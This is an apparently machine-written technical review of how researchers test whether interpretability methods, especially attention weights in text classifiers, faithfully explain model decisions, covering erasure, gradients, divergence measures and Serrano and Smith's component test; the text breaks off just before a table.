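# Standards for testing whether interpretability methods faithfully explain model decisions

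## What a faithful explanation is

Interpretability is the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. An interpretability method explains a trained model's output in a form that a person can read, such as a list of the words that mattered most, a paragraph of prose, or a diagram of the parts of the network that produced the output. The explanation can be wrong, and it leaves out nearly all of the very large number of arithmetic operations that a neural network uses to reach its output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what produced the output. Researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, which vary in strictness. Some check only whether a number inside the model reflects the importance of the item it belongs to, while others check whether the explanation accounts for the whole decision.

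Much of the early argument concerned text classifiers with an attention layer. They are small enough to follow from one end to the other.

### From words to a prediction

When a classifier that labels film reviews as negative or positive processes the text "what a waste", it first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. At this stage, the vector for "waste" is the same whatever words surround it. The encoder, the layers that turn input words into representations, then converts the three vectors into new ones, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, one for each position.

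Encoders usually mix information between words, to an extent that depends on their design. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, compared three designs. Their recurrent encoders process the full sequence in both directions, so the representation at "waste" can carry information from every other word. Their convolutional encoders use only the two neighbours on either side. Some of their models had no encoder, so each representation depends only on its own word.

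The attention layer then reduces the representations to a single vector. It gives each one a score and turns the scores into shares. In the version that Serrano and Smith tested, the weight $\alpha_i$ on representation $h_i$ is

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot c)}$$

where training sets the values of $W$, $b$ and $c$. The product $u_i \cdot c$ is the score. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose the scores for "what", "a" and "waste" are 1, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80, so the weights are 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844. Softmax stretches differences: a lead of two points in score has become a weight more than seven times as large.

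The layer multiplies each representation by its weight and adds up the results, here $0.114h_1 + 0.042h_2 + 0.844h_3$. A final layer converts this one vector into output probabilities, perhaps 0.93 for negative and 0.07 for positive.

Attention weights are easy to extract, and there is exactly one per word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note this convenience and find that people who use attention as an explanation often want to know which input words were most relevant to the prediction. The weights are usually shown as a heat map, which shades each word by its weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show one for a review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model's output is 0.01, which is firmly negative, and a reader could easily conclude from the shading that "waste" was largely responsible.

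According to Serrano and Smith, a reader takes such a picture as a ranking of importance, in which item $i$ mattered more to the output than item $j$ if $i$ has more attention.

The formula does not guarantee that. A weight sets how much of a representation enters the sum, but the effect on the output also depends on what the representation contains. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are identical, the sum is the same under any weights, so ranking the words by weight is meaningless. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so the shading cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. The heat map assigns the weight of 0.844 to the word "waste", but the weight belongs to the representation at that position, which a recurrent encoder may have filled with information from elsewhere in the review.

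### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers had often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other.

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still seem implausible to people. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts held back from training. The paper explains the classifier's predictions with LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text, records how the classifier responds, and fits a short list of weighted words to the responses. For one post, the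 words behind the "Atheism" prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, so the explanation is implausible, but it is very likely faithful. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class, so training for accuracy would push a classifier to use it. If another method had highlighted "God" and "belief" in the same post, readers would have preferred its explanation, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

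The example also suggests why human ratings cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Raters don't know the model's own reason for the label, so they compare the explanation with what would be a good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The common practice of scoring an explanation by its overlap with words that human annotators have highlighted has the same problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats that overlap as a proxy for plausibility, and reports that explanations consisting of pairs of text spans showed a trade-off between agreement with annotators and one of the standard measures of faithfulness.

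An explanation can help people do a task without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking maps, so they accept the correct answers, doubt the incorrect ones, and perform better at the task. By design, though, the maps have no relation to what the model used.

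Recent experiments support the same conclusion. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies models trained with guidance on which evidence to use, in a controlled setting where a misleading shortcut was available. Some kinds of guidance improved the plausibility of explanations much more consistently than their fidelity (faithfulness). Another kind made models more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered the fidelity score.

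The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters in court and in lending. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because it encourages unwarranted trust. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices that United States law requires when a lender refuses a credit application. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. If they only had to sound reasonable, a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

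An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong. Serrano and Smith count a model as interpretable even when its output is wrong, so long as the explanation faithfully gives the factors behind that output. Mistakes are often what people most want explained, and a faithful explanation of a mistake will tend to look odd. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, give an example from a sentiment classifier. The sentence was "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and its correct label was strongly positive. Deleting "bonehead" moved the model towards that label, so the word had made the model's prediction less positive. A faithful explanation has to show this, even though a human reader can see that "bonehead" is not a criticism here. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness because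 they bring in assumptions about what the model should have done.

### Erasure and gradients

To check an importance ranking, one needs some other way of finding out what mattered. Two approaches dominate.

Erasure is the more direct method. It measures how much the output changes when an item is removed and the model is run again. Li and colleagues applied it to input words, single dimensions of word vectors, and units in the intermediate layers. They scored each item's importance by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the item is removed. They used the correct label partly because they wanted to find the causes of errors; to explain a decision, one would track the class the model chose. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision, which accounts for words that act together. Removing one word at a time is often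 called leave-one-out.

Leave-one-out can miss important inputs when they are redundant. Suppose a question on a web forum mentions football in two sentences, and either one is enough for a model to classify the question as "Sports". Erasing either sentence alone leaves the prediction almost unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both an importance of about zero, although the decision depends entirely on them.

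A gradient measures something different: how fast the output would change if one nudged an item's numbers by a tiny amount. It is cheap, because a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every word at once, whereas leave-one-out needs a fresh run for each word. But it describes only the immediate surroundings of the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) has a one-variable example in which the two approaches flatly disagree. Let

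$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. At $x = 2$ the output is 1. Setting $x$ to 0 brings the output down to 0, so by erasure $x$ is responsible for everything. The function, however, is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is exactly 0 and by that measure $x$ is irrelevant. Neither calculation contains a mistake. One asks what happens when the input goes away and the other asks what happens when it shifts slightly.

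Jain and Wallace, who compared attention with gradient-based and leave-one-out measures of feature importance, say that neither should count as "ground truth". If a feature ranking disagrees with one such measure, either could be wrong. There is more reason to suspect the ranking if it disagrees with several measures that largely agree with each other.

### How much the output changed

Erasure tests also need a way to measure how much the model's output changes. Here $p$ denotes the output probabilities before the intervention and $q$ those after it.

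Total variation distance adds up the absolute changes over all classes and halves the result:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the probability of "negative" falls by the same amount, and the distance is half the sum of the two changes, or (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. The distance ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

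Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Because the Jensen-Shannon divergence uses ratios of probabilities, it gives more weight to a change in a class whose probability was close to 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, it cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

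A decision flip is a yes-or-no measure: did the top-scoring class change? The table applies all three to a two-class model.

| Probability of "positive" | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Decision flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.005 | yes |
| 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.026 | no |
| 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.119 | no |

The smallest change on the list, by Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the only one that flips the decision. A flip shows that an intervention moved the model's output across a decision boundary, which may already have been very close. Two tests of the same explanation can therefore give different results because they measure the output differently. Serrano and Smith measure changes in output with Jensen-Shannon divergence and decision flips. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance for outputs and Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare sets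 of attention weights. Decision flips suit classifiers with few classes. In translation or language modelling, as Serrano and Smith point out, almost anything might change the top choice, so a flip carries little information.

### Why there is usually no answer key

All these measures are indirect. Anyone with the model can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but these do not describe the computation in terms that a person could compare with the explanation, such as "it relied on these four words". Sun writes that there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning, and that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Annotators cannot supply this ground truth, for the same reason that they cannot rate faithfulness.

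Brute force could conceivably produce an answer key for some narrow questions. Serrano and Smith say that the gold standard for their own tests would be the smallest set of items whose removal flips the model's decision. Finding that set for certain could require trying every subset, and a 104-word text, the average length in one of their datasets, has about $2 \times 10^{31}$ subsets of words. They compared rankings of the items with one another instead. If removing items in one ranking's order flips the decision after fewer removals than another's, the second ranking did not find the smallest set.

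Even an exhaustive search can test only the claim it was set up to test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that one can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim, and that the usual forms of explanation do not specify what they claim. For the forum question with two football sentences, an explanation might highlight only the first. This explanation is true if the highlight means that the first sentence is enough to produce the label "Sports", but false if it means that the label depends on that sentence, because the second would have produced the label anyway.

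## The two claims, and why the narrower one is tested first

People who shade the words of a text by attention weight rarely state what the shading means. It could mean that the weights rank the vectors that enter the weighted sum, which is a claim about one layer. Or it could mean that the weights rank the words by how much they influenced the decision, which is a claim about the whole computation from text to label.

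### What each claim says

The component claim is that a higher attention weight on a representation means a larger effect of that representation on the output. Take the representations as the encoder left them, and let $E(h_i)$ be the change in the output when one erases $h_i$ at the attention layer. For any two items in a text, the claim is that

$$\alpha_i > \alpha_j \;\Rightarrow\; E(h_i) > E(h_j)$$

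This claim is about the encoder's vectors rather than the words, so it might still be true even if the encoder could scramble a sentence beyond recognition.

The whole-decision claim is that the weights, read as a heat map over the words, show why the model decided as it did. Jain and Wallace describe the assumption behind such heat maps: words with high attention are "responsible for" the output. At a minimum, this requires

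$$\alpha_i > \alpha_j \;\Rightarrow\; E(x_i) > E(x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the word itself and $E(x_i)$ is the change in the output when one removes it from the text before the encoder runs.

Jain and Wallace wanted more than a correct ranking. They expected a different set of attention weights to produce a different prediction, because it suggests a different explanation of the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention may be one explanation of a decision without being the only one. The inequality above can be tested without settling this dispute, because a heat map that ranks the words wrongly fails on either view.

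Serrano and Smith tested only the component claim, which they describe as the "lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet". Using attention as a complete explanation of a decision is, in their words, "a higher bar". They call their standard low because the representations may already differ from the input words in ways that nobody can interpret.

Wiegreffe and Pinter find a similar division in how the literature defines transparency. Under one definition, a model is partly transparent if a person can understand what a specific part of it corresponds to. Attention weights seem to qualify because they weight the encoder's outputs in a way that is easy to understand. Jain and Wallace apply a stricter standard, which Wiegreffe and Pinter consider closer to understanding the whole model.

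The two claims are easy to confuse. Bastings and Filippova write that all three of these 2019 studies asked whether attention represents the responsibility of each input token (a word or piece of a word) for the prediction. That fairly describes Jain and Wallace's question, but Serrano and Smith had set that question aside when describing their method. The ambiguity persists in newer work. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reviews the dispute and maintains that its own model's attention scores over the sentences of a legal case "definitely provide some useful explanation". This could mean that the vector for a sentence weighed heavily in a late layer, or that the sentence as written led to the prediction.

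### A model with two words

An invented example, not one from the literature, is enough to separate the claims. The text is "dreadful film", and every representation is a single number instead of a vector. "Dreadful" has the value −2 and "film" has the value 0. The encoder swaps them, so $h_1 = 0$ is at the position of "dreadful" and $h_2 = -2$ is at the position of "film". The output is the probability that the review is positive:

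$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\alpha_1 h_1 + \alpha_2 h_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With no evidence either way, the sum is 0 and the output is 0.5. Erasing a representation means setting its weight to 0 and leaving the other weight unchanged. Erasing a word means setting its value to 0 before the swap and leaving both weights unchanged.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
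| Output | 0.168 | 0.401 |
| Change after erasing $h_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Change after erasing $h_2$ | 0.332 | 0.099 |
| Change after erasing "dreadful" | 0.332 | 0.099 |
| Change after erasing "film" | 0 | 0 |

In case A the component claim holds, because the larger weight is on the representation with the larger effect. But the heat map puts 0.8 on "film", which has no effect on the output.

In case B the component claim fails because the larger weight is on $h_1$, which contains nothing. The heat map still highlights the right word, "dreadful", because two errors cancel. The encoder moved the word's information to the other position, and the attention layer put most of its weight on the word's original position.

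Neither claim strictly entails the other. The component claim is weaker only in the sense that it is less demanding. Inferring a correct ranking of words from a correct ranking of representations requires assuming that each representation carries mainly the information of its own word. This is true by construction in a model with no encoder, but it must be checked in other models.

One could object that case B is not a success for the heat map, because a map that is right by luck hardly shows *why* the model decided as it did. If the whole-decision claim also requires the model to work as readers imagine, with the word's information staying in place and the weight governing how much it counts, then it includes the component claim and case B fails both. That is a reasonable requirement for an explanation. But a test that only compares rankings of words can't distinguish luck from a correct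 account in a single text. It would need many texts, because a map that is right only by luck should be wrong on some of them.

Case B also depends on how one erases. Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. Erasing $h_1$ then gives $h_2$ a weight of 1 and moves the output from 0.401 to 0.119. That is a change of 0.282, against 0.099 for erasing $h_2$, so the component claim now holds. In general, if $s$ is the original weighted sum, erasing item $i$ and rescaling shifts the sum by

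$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,|s - h_i|$$

A representation therefore has a large effect only if it has weight and differs from the weighted average. With two items, the expression reduces to $\alpha_i|h_1 - h_2|$, so the item with more weight always shifts the sum further.

Adding a third word breaks the pattern. Suppose the text is "dreadful film again", where "again" also has the value 0, and the encoder produces $h_1 = -1$, $h_2 = -2$ and $h_3 = 0$ by copying half of the value of "dreadful" to its own position and all of it to the next. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum is −1, which equals $h_1$. Erasing $h_1$ and rescaling therefore leaves the output unchanged at 0.269, while erasing $h_2$ or $h_3$ changes it by about 0.05. The representation with the most weight has the least effect, but the heat map correctly highlights "dreadful", the only word that matters. Under either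 way of erasing, then, one claim can be true while the other is false.

Real encoders do something like the swap. Serrano and Smith cite earlier work on machine translation in which recurrent encoders shifted information between words, so the attention layer aligned words with their translations one position off.

### Both claims measured on the same models

Trained models show the same separation. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers whose encoder was either a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network, or a small Transformer. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, also uses attention layers for the encoding. For each model, they compared the ranking by final attention weight with the ranking by leave-one-out importance, first for the input words and then for the encoder's representations. The table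 gives the average agreement as Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.

| Encoder | Dataset | Agreement with importance of words | Agreement with importance of representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | IMDb film reviews | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM | 20News newsgroup posts | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BiLSTM | SST review sentences | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Transformer | IMDb film reviews | 0.20 | 0.10 |
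| Transformer | 20News newsgroup posts | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformer | SST review sentences | 0.33 | 0.16 |

For the BiLSTMs, attention was a fairly good guide to which representations mattered but a poor guide to which words did. On their own, these results suggest that the component claim is easier to satisfy. For the Transformers, however, the gap disappeared or reversed. This may be because a Transformer encoder can make the representations of a text similar to one another. Each is then close to the weighted average, so erasing any one of them changes the output little, and their order of importance is mostly noise.

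The difference was larger when Meister and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that can give many items a weight of exactly 0. In the BiLSTMs, agreement with the importance of representations rose to between 0.98 and 0.99, while agreement with the importance of words stayed between 0.23 and 0.34. Part of this rise is expected because an item with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum. Sparse attention had appealed to researchers because it seemed to trace a decision to a few words, but in this test it traced the decision only to a few representations.

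The study also tested the assumption that connects the two claims, which is that each representation stands for a single word. For each representation, it calculated how widely influence was spread over the input words, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has equal influence). The averages on the three datasets were 0.71, 0.75 and 0.93 for the softmax BiLSTMs and 0.76, 0.48 and 0.73 for the Transformers, so these representations do not stand for single words.

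Gradients give a much kinder picture of the component claim. By that measure, the Transformers' attention agreed with the importance of representations at 0.76, 0.62 and 0.89. But much of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. If $c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ is the weighted sum and the weights stay fixed, then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_i} = \alpha_i \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial c}$$

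The second factor is the same for every item, so the size of the gradient ranks the items in the same order as their weights, whatever the representations contain. In case B, this calculation would rank the empty $h_1$ first. The measured agreement is below 1, presumably because changing a representation also changes the weights. Erasure is the better test here because it can contradict the attention ranking, which a gradient with fixed weights always reproduces.

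### Reasons to start with the component claim

Serrano and Smith give one reason for starting with the narrower claim, which is that erasing at the attention layer separates its effects from those of the encoder. When a heat map over words fails, either the attention layer or the encoder could be at fault. Jain and Wallace had this problem when they found only weak agreement between attention and the importance of words. They conjectured that the recurrent encoder was the cause, because it mixes the words. Agreement was stronger in models with a much simpler encoder, which supports the conjecture, but those were different models with different parameters. Erasing after the encoder has finished tests the attention layer of the same model.

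The separation isn't perfect. An encoder can copy the same evidence into many representations, so that removing one of them hardly changes the output. The attention layer's weights still fail to rank its own inputs by importance, but the encoder may have created the conditions for that failure. Serrano and Smith therefore also varied the encoder.

Another reason to test the component claim first is that attention is more likely to pass this test. The weights multiply these representations directly, one step before the final classification. If they don't reflect the importance of what they multiply, it is hard to see why they would reflect the importance of words several layers earlier, except through a coincidence like the one in case B. A failure here is therefore stronger evidence against attention than a failure of the heat map would be. Serrano (2024), in her doctoral dissertation *Experiment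 Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, calls the component claim the "most conservative hypothesis" about attention, and a sensible starting point for that reason.

Meister and colleagues argue the same way about word rankings. They accept that scores for individual words are a limited form of interpretability, and reason that if attention cannot supply even these, it would probably fail to meet stricter demands too. This inference is uncertain because a test that seems easier can turn out to be harder. Their own Transformers did no better on representations than on words when measured by leave-one-out.

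The choice of task also affects the chance that attention weights pass the test. Bastings and Filippova cite a criticism by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) that studies of attention have concentrated on classifiers of single texts, where attention may have little effect on the output. Making the attention weights uniform makes a translation model much worse, whereas random weights barely affect text classification. The component test examines the weights in the part of the model where they are most likely to pass, but they may be more likely to pass in a model other than a classifier.

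The component test is also more practical because it takes less computation. Serrano and Smith's largest test set has 650,000 Amazon reviews, averaging 73 words each. Removing each word in turn and rerunning the model would take more than 47 million passes through the entire network. In the component test, the encoder runs once per text, and each erasure repeats only the weighted sum and the final classification layer.

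The test also requires no new training. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wanted alternative attention weights to come from properly trained models, estimate that their study took about 250 training runs of 10 minutes to two hours each. And because retraining produces a different model, researchers have to argue that results about it apply to the original.

Finally, the component test leaves the text intact. Deleting a word from a review may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova note that the probability may then drop because the input is strange, not because the word was important. Erasing items at the attention layer avoids this problem for the encoder but can create a similar one for the classifier. If an item with 80% of the weight is removed and nothing else changes, the weighted sum may shrink closer to zero than it ever did in training. Serrano and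 Smith rescale the remaining weights to avoid this.

### Two objections from inside the model

The component test depends on changing a weight by hand, and some researchers doubt that this makes sense. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights come from a part of the model that was trained together with the rest, and that detaching the weights from that part degrades the model. They were responding to Jain and Wallace, who had substituted whole new sets of weights, but the objection also applies to setting a single weight to zero. Grimsley and colleagues (2020), as Bastings and Filippova summarise them, go further. A causal explanation requires that one can change one thing while holding everything else constant, and they argue that nobody can do this with attention in a deep network.

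This last argument seems too strong for the final attention layer of a classifier. The model computes the representations before the weights, so changing a weight alters only the weighted sum and the output. The narrower worry about unnatural inputs is better founded, because softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero. Zeroing a weight therefore shows how the trained classifier responds without a representation, not what the model would have done if it had learned to ignore that representation. The component claim is about how the trained classifier responds.

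The lack of a known correct ranking is a more serious problem. To test claims about which words a model used, researchers can sometimes build texts in which only certain words could have supplied the answer. Serrano explains that this does not work inside the model because the encoder may have moved or combined the information from those words, so the evidence could be in any of the representations. In most models, nobody can say in advance which representation a correct ranking should put first.

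She replies by comparing attention with rival rankings, which doesn't require knowing the correct ranking. This comparison is better at showing that attention ranks poorly than that it ranks well, because even if no rival tested beats attention, one that nobody tried might.

### Saliency methods as an alternative

A more basic objection is that hardly anyone wants a ranking of internal vectors. Bastings and Filippova complain that papers about attention often fail to say what an explanation is for and who will use it. The goal is usually to find the relevant input words, and they take the user to be the model's developer, who needs faithfulness above all to understand the model and perhaps fix it. They see no reason to use attention for that goal and user, because saliency methods produce exactly what the developer wants.

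A saliency method gives each input word a score for its contribution to a particular prediction. The methods that Bastings and Filippova review include:

- **Gradient × input**, which multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's own vector.
- **Integrated gradients**, which averages gradients along a path from a blank baseline input to the real one, so that a flat stretch of the function does not hide a word's contribution.
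- **Layer-wise relevance propagation**, which starts with the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the words.
- **Occlusion**, which is erasure applied to one input word at a time.

These methods typically cover the full computation from word vectors to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way.

The two-word model shows both the advantage and a trap. The output to explain is the weighted sum, with the weights held fixed. Because of the swap, this sum equals $\alpha_1$ times the value of "film" plus $\alpha_2$ times the value of "dreadful".

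| | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, "dreadful" | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Case A, "film" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Case B, "dreadful" | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Case B, "film" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Gradient × input gives the correct answer in both cases, and its minus sign shows that the word counted against a positive label, which an attention weight cannot show. The plain gradient picks the wrong word in case B because it measures how much the output would change if the input changed, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity. The output is very sensitive to the value at "film", but that value is 0, so it contributes nothing. They reserve "saliency" for the contribution an input actually makes.

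They also reject the argument that attention is convenient. A developer can obtain gradients with one line of code in a standard framework, and many saliency methods still need very little compute. They see some irony in checking attention against gradient-based measures, as Jain and Wallace did, because if those measures are good enough to judge attention, researchers could use them instead. They also cite a 2019 study by Ding, Xu and Koehn that obtained better word alignments from saliency methods even in translation, where researchers first used attention to show which words correspond.

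This argument is very strong against using attention as a shortcut to find important words, but it doesn't make the component claim pointless. Bastings and Filippova call the role of attention in a model a legitimate subject of research. For someone who wants to know what an attention layer does, the relation between its weights and its own inputs is an obvious place to start. They also allow that attention may be useful to other people for other purposes. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster with attention trained under human supervision than with random or unsupervised attention.

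They also list several weaknesses of their alternative. Some saliency methods give unintuitive results or violate properties that an attribution method should have. Even a correct list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense, because it can hardly show how a deep network combined the words. The plain gradient in case B covers the entire path from the words to the weighted sum and still ranks the words wrongly, so broad coverage does not guarantee a faithful ranking, and saliency methods need their own tests. Serrano, who began with the component claim, calls the question of which inputs a model used most heavily "still very important" and takes it up in the next chapter of her dissertation.

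### Which attention weights in a Transformer

The classifiers in the 2019 debate mostly had a single attention layer over the words, so nobody needed to ask which weights to test. A Transformer applies attention in every layer, usually with several heads, which are separate sets of attention weights that operate side by side. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the output of one such layer at position $i$. Apart from a constant term, it is

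$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j,h}\, v_h(x_j)\, W_h^O$$

The index $j$ runs over the current and earlier positions, $h$ runs over the heads, and $x_j$ is the representation that enters the layer at position $j$. The function $v_h$ and the matrix $W_h^O$ transform that representation before it joins the sum. The weights of one head at one position sum to 1. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, so a text of 100 tokens produces 14,400 separate sets of weights. A large weight on a transformed vector close to zero contributes very little to the sum, so the problem in case B recurs in every set.

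Attention also mixes information between tokens, and a real model repeats this over many layers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a single attention operation for the last of three tokens, which places 30.9% of the weight on the first token, 44.0% on the second and 25.1% on the third, so about three quarters of the weight is on the other two tokens. When the next layer assigns a weight to "the third token", it weights a vector that already contains information from all three. A real model also has residual connections, which carry a vector around an attention layer unchanged, so information can reach the output without passing through the head that a researcher has erased.

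Serrano acknowledges that a Transformer's "many, many attention mechanisms" make it hard to decide which to examine. She reports that much of the later research has looked for broad patterns in the weights instead of testing how a particular set of weights relates to the output. Serrano and Smith's original study tested only final attention layers, and they warned that lower layers and designs with several heads might behave differently.

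Averaging over the heads avoids the choice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the group of cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 both times. The paper cautions that attention weights are a "routing" signal and do not directly indicate what information a model uses. An average can also hide a single head that behaved differently when the model failed, so the near-identical figures do not show that attention played no part in the failures.

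Others use the weights themselves to choose between heads. Sun describes a method that treats an input token with a larger weight as more important to the next token, provided that the token's contribution is positive, and rates each head by the sum of these importances. Without this condition, every head would get the same rating, because a head's weights sum to 1. But the method still assumes that, among tokens with positive contributions, more weight means more importance, so it relies on the component claim to choose what to examine.

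Researchers can instead trace the output back through the network to see which attention components influence it most. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this for a model that had been trained further to make its attention sparse. In a case study of how the model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small", five attention components in late layers accounted for 80% of the measured influence between the two, which is few enough to test one by one. A similar analysis of the ordinary, dense model took more computation and produced a much more complicated picture, so choosing which components to test became easy only after the extra training.

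## Testing whether attention weights reflect importance inside the model

Serrano and Smith tested the component claim on text classifiers from 2019, which are much smaller than current language models. They tested only the last attention layer in each classifier, whose output goes directly to the classification layer.

### How to erase a representation

Anyone with a trained classifier of this kind can repeat the test:

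1. Run the classifier on a text. Record the representations, their attention weights and the output probabilities $p$.
2. Choose the items to erase and set their weights to 0.
3. Divide each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights, so that they again sum to 1.
4. Compute the new weighted sum and run the final classification layer on it. This gives new probabilities $q$.
5. Compare $p$ with $q$ by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and check whether the top class has changed.

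The attention weights for the review "what a waste" were 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844. Erasing the representation at "waste" and rescaling the other two weights gives 0.731 and 0.269. Because each item's score depends only on its own representation, softmax would give the same weights if the attention layer had received only those two items. The encoder does not run again, so the two remaining representations still contain any information it copied from "waste".

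Serrano and Smith used four datasets. The models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted each review's rating in the other three.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 | 72–76% |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 | 45–50% |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 | 50–57% |
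| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 | 58–63% |

Half of the models follow the earlier hierarchical attention network design. One attention layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and a second combines the sentence vectors into a vector for the whole text. The test applies to the second layer, so in these sentence-level models an "item" is a sentence. The other models are word-level and have a single attention layer over all the words. Both kinds came with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder, which makes six architectures. Training each architecture on four datasets gives 24 models.

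Some of these models are not very accurate. The Amazon models did worse than published ones, perhaps because their word vectors were insufficiently trained and memory was short. Low accuracy does not invalidate the test, which concerns the label the model chose, whether or not it was correct. Serrano and Smith also report the same patterns on the datasets where their models matched or came close to published accuracy, which suggests that poorly trained attention does not explain the patterns.

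### Removing one item

The simplest version of the test erases a single item. Let $i^*$ be the item with the highest weight in a text, and let $r$ be a different item picked at random. The test erases each of them separately and takes the difference between the two effects:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JSD}(p, q_{i^*}) - \mathrm{JSD}(p, q_r)$$

A positive value means the top item had the larger effect, as the component claim predicts. Serrano and Smith found positive values in the vast majority of texts. Nearly all the negative values were close to zero, and most came from texts in which the two items had similar weights. The sentence-level models for Yahoo Answers were an exception, with more negative values at larger gaps in weight.

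This test is lenient, so it would be surprising if attention had done much worse. Erasing item $i$ and rescaling the remaining weights moves the weighted sum by $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$ times the distance between that sum and $h_i$. This multiplier is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, so erasing the item with weight 0.5 moves the sum further unless its representation is more than nine times closer to the sum than the other item's. Erasing an item with a much larger weight will therefore almost always move the sum further, whatever the representations contain.

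The effect sizes are more informative and less favourable to attention. Even where the top item led by 0.4, many differences were close to zero. An item with a lead of 0.4 has a weight of at least 0.4 and so a multiplier of at least 0.67. If erasing it changes almost nothing, then either its representation was close to the weighted sum, or it differed in ways that don't affect the last layer's output, or the prediction was so confident that the shift barely changed it. The effects grew clearly only at larger gaps, when one item had most of the weight.

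Decision flips are easier to interpret. Serrano gives the following percentages of test texts for the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

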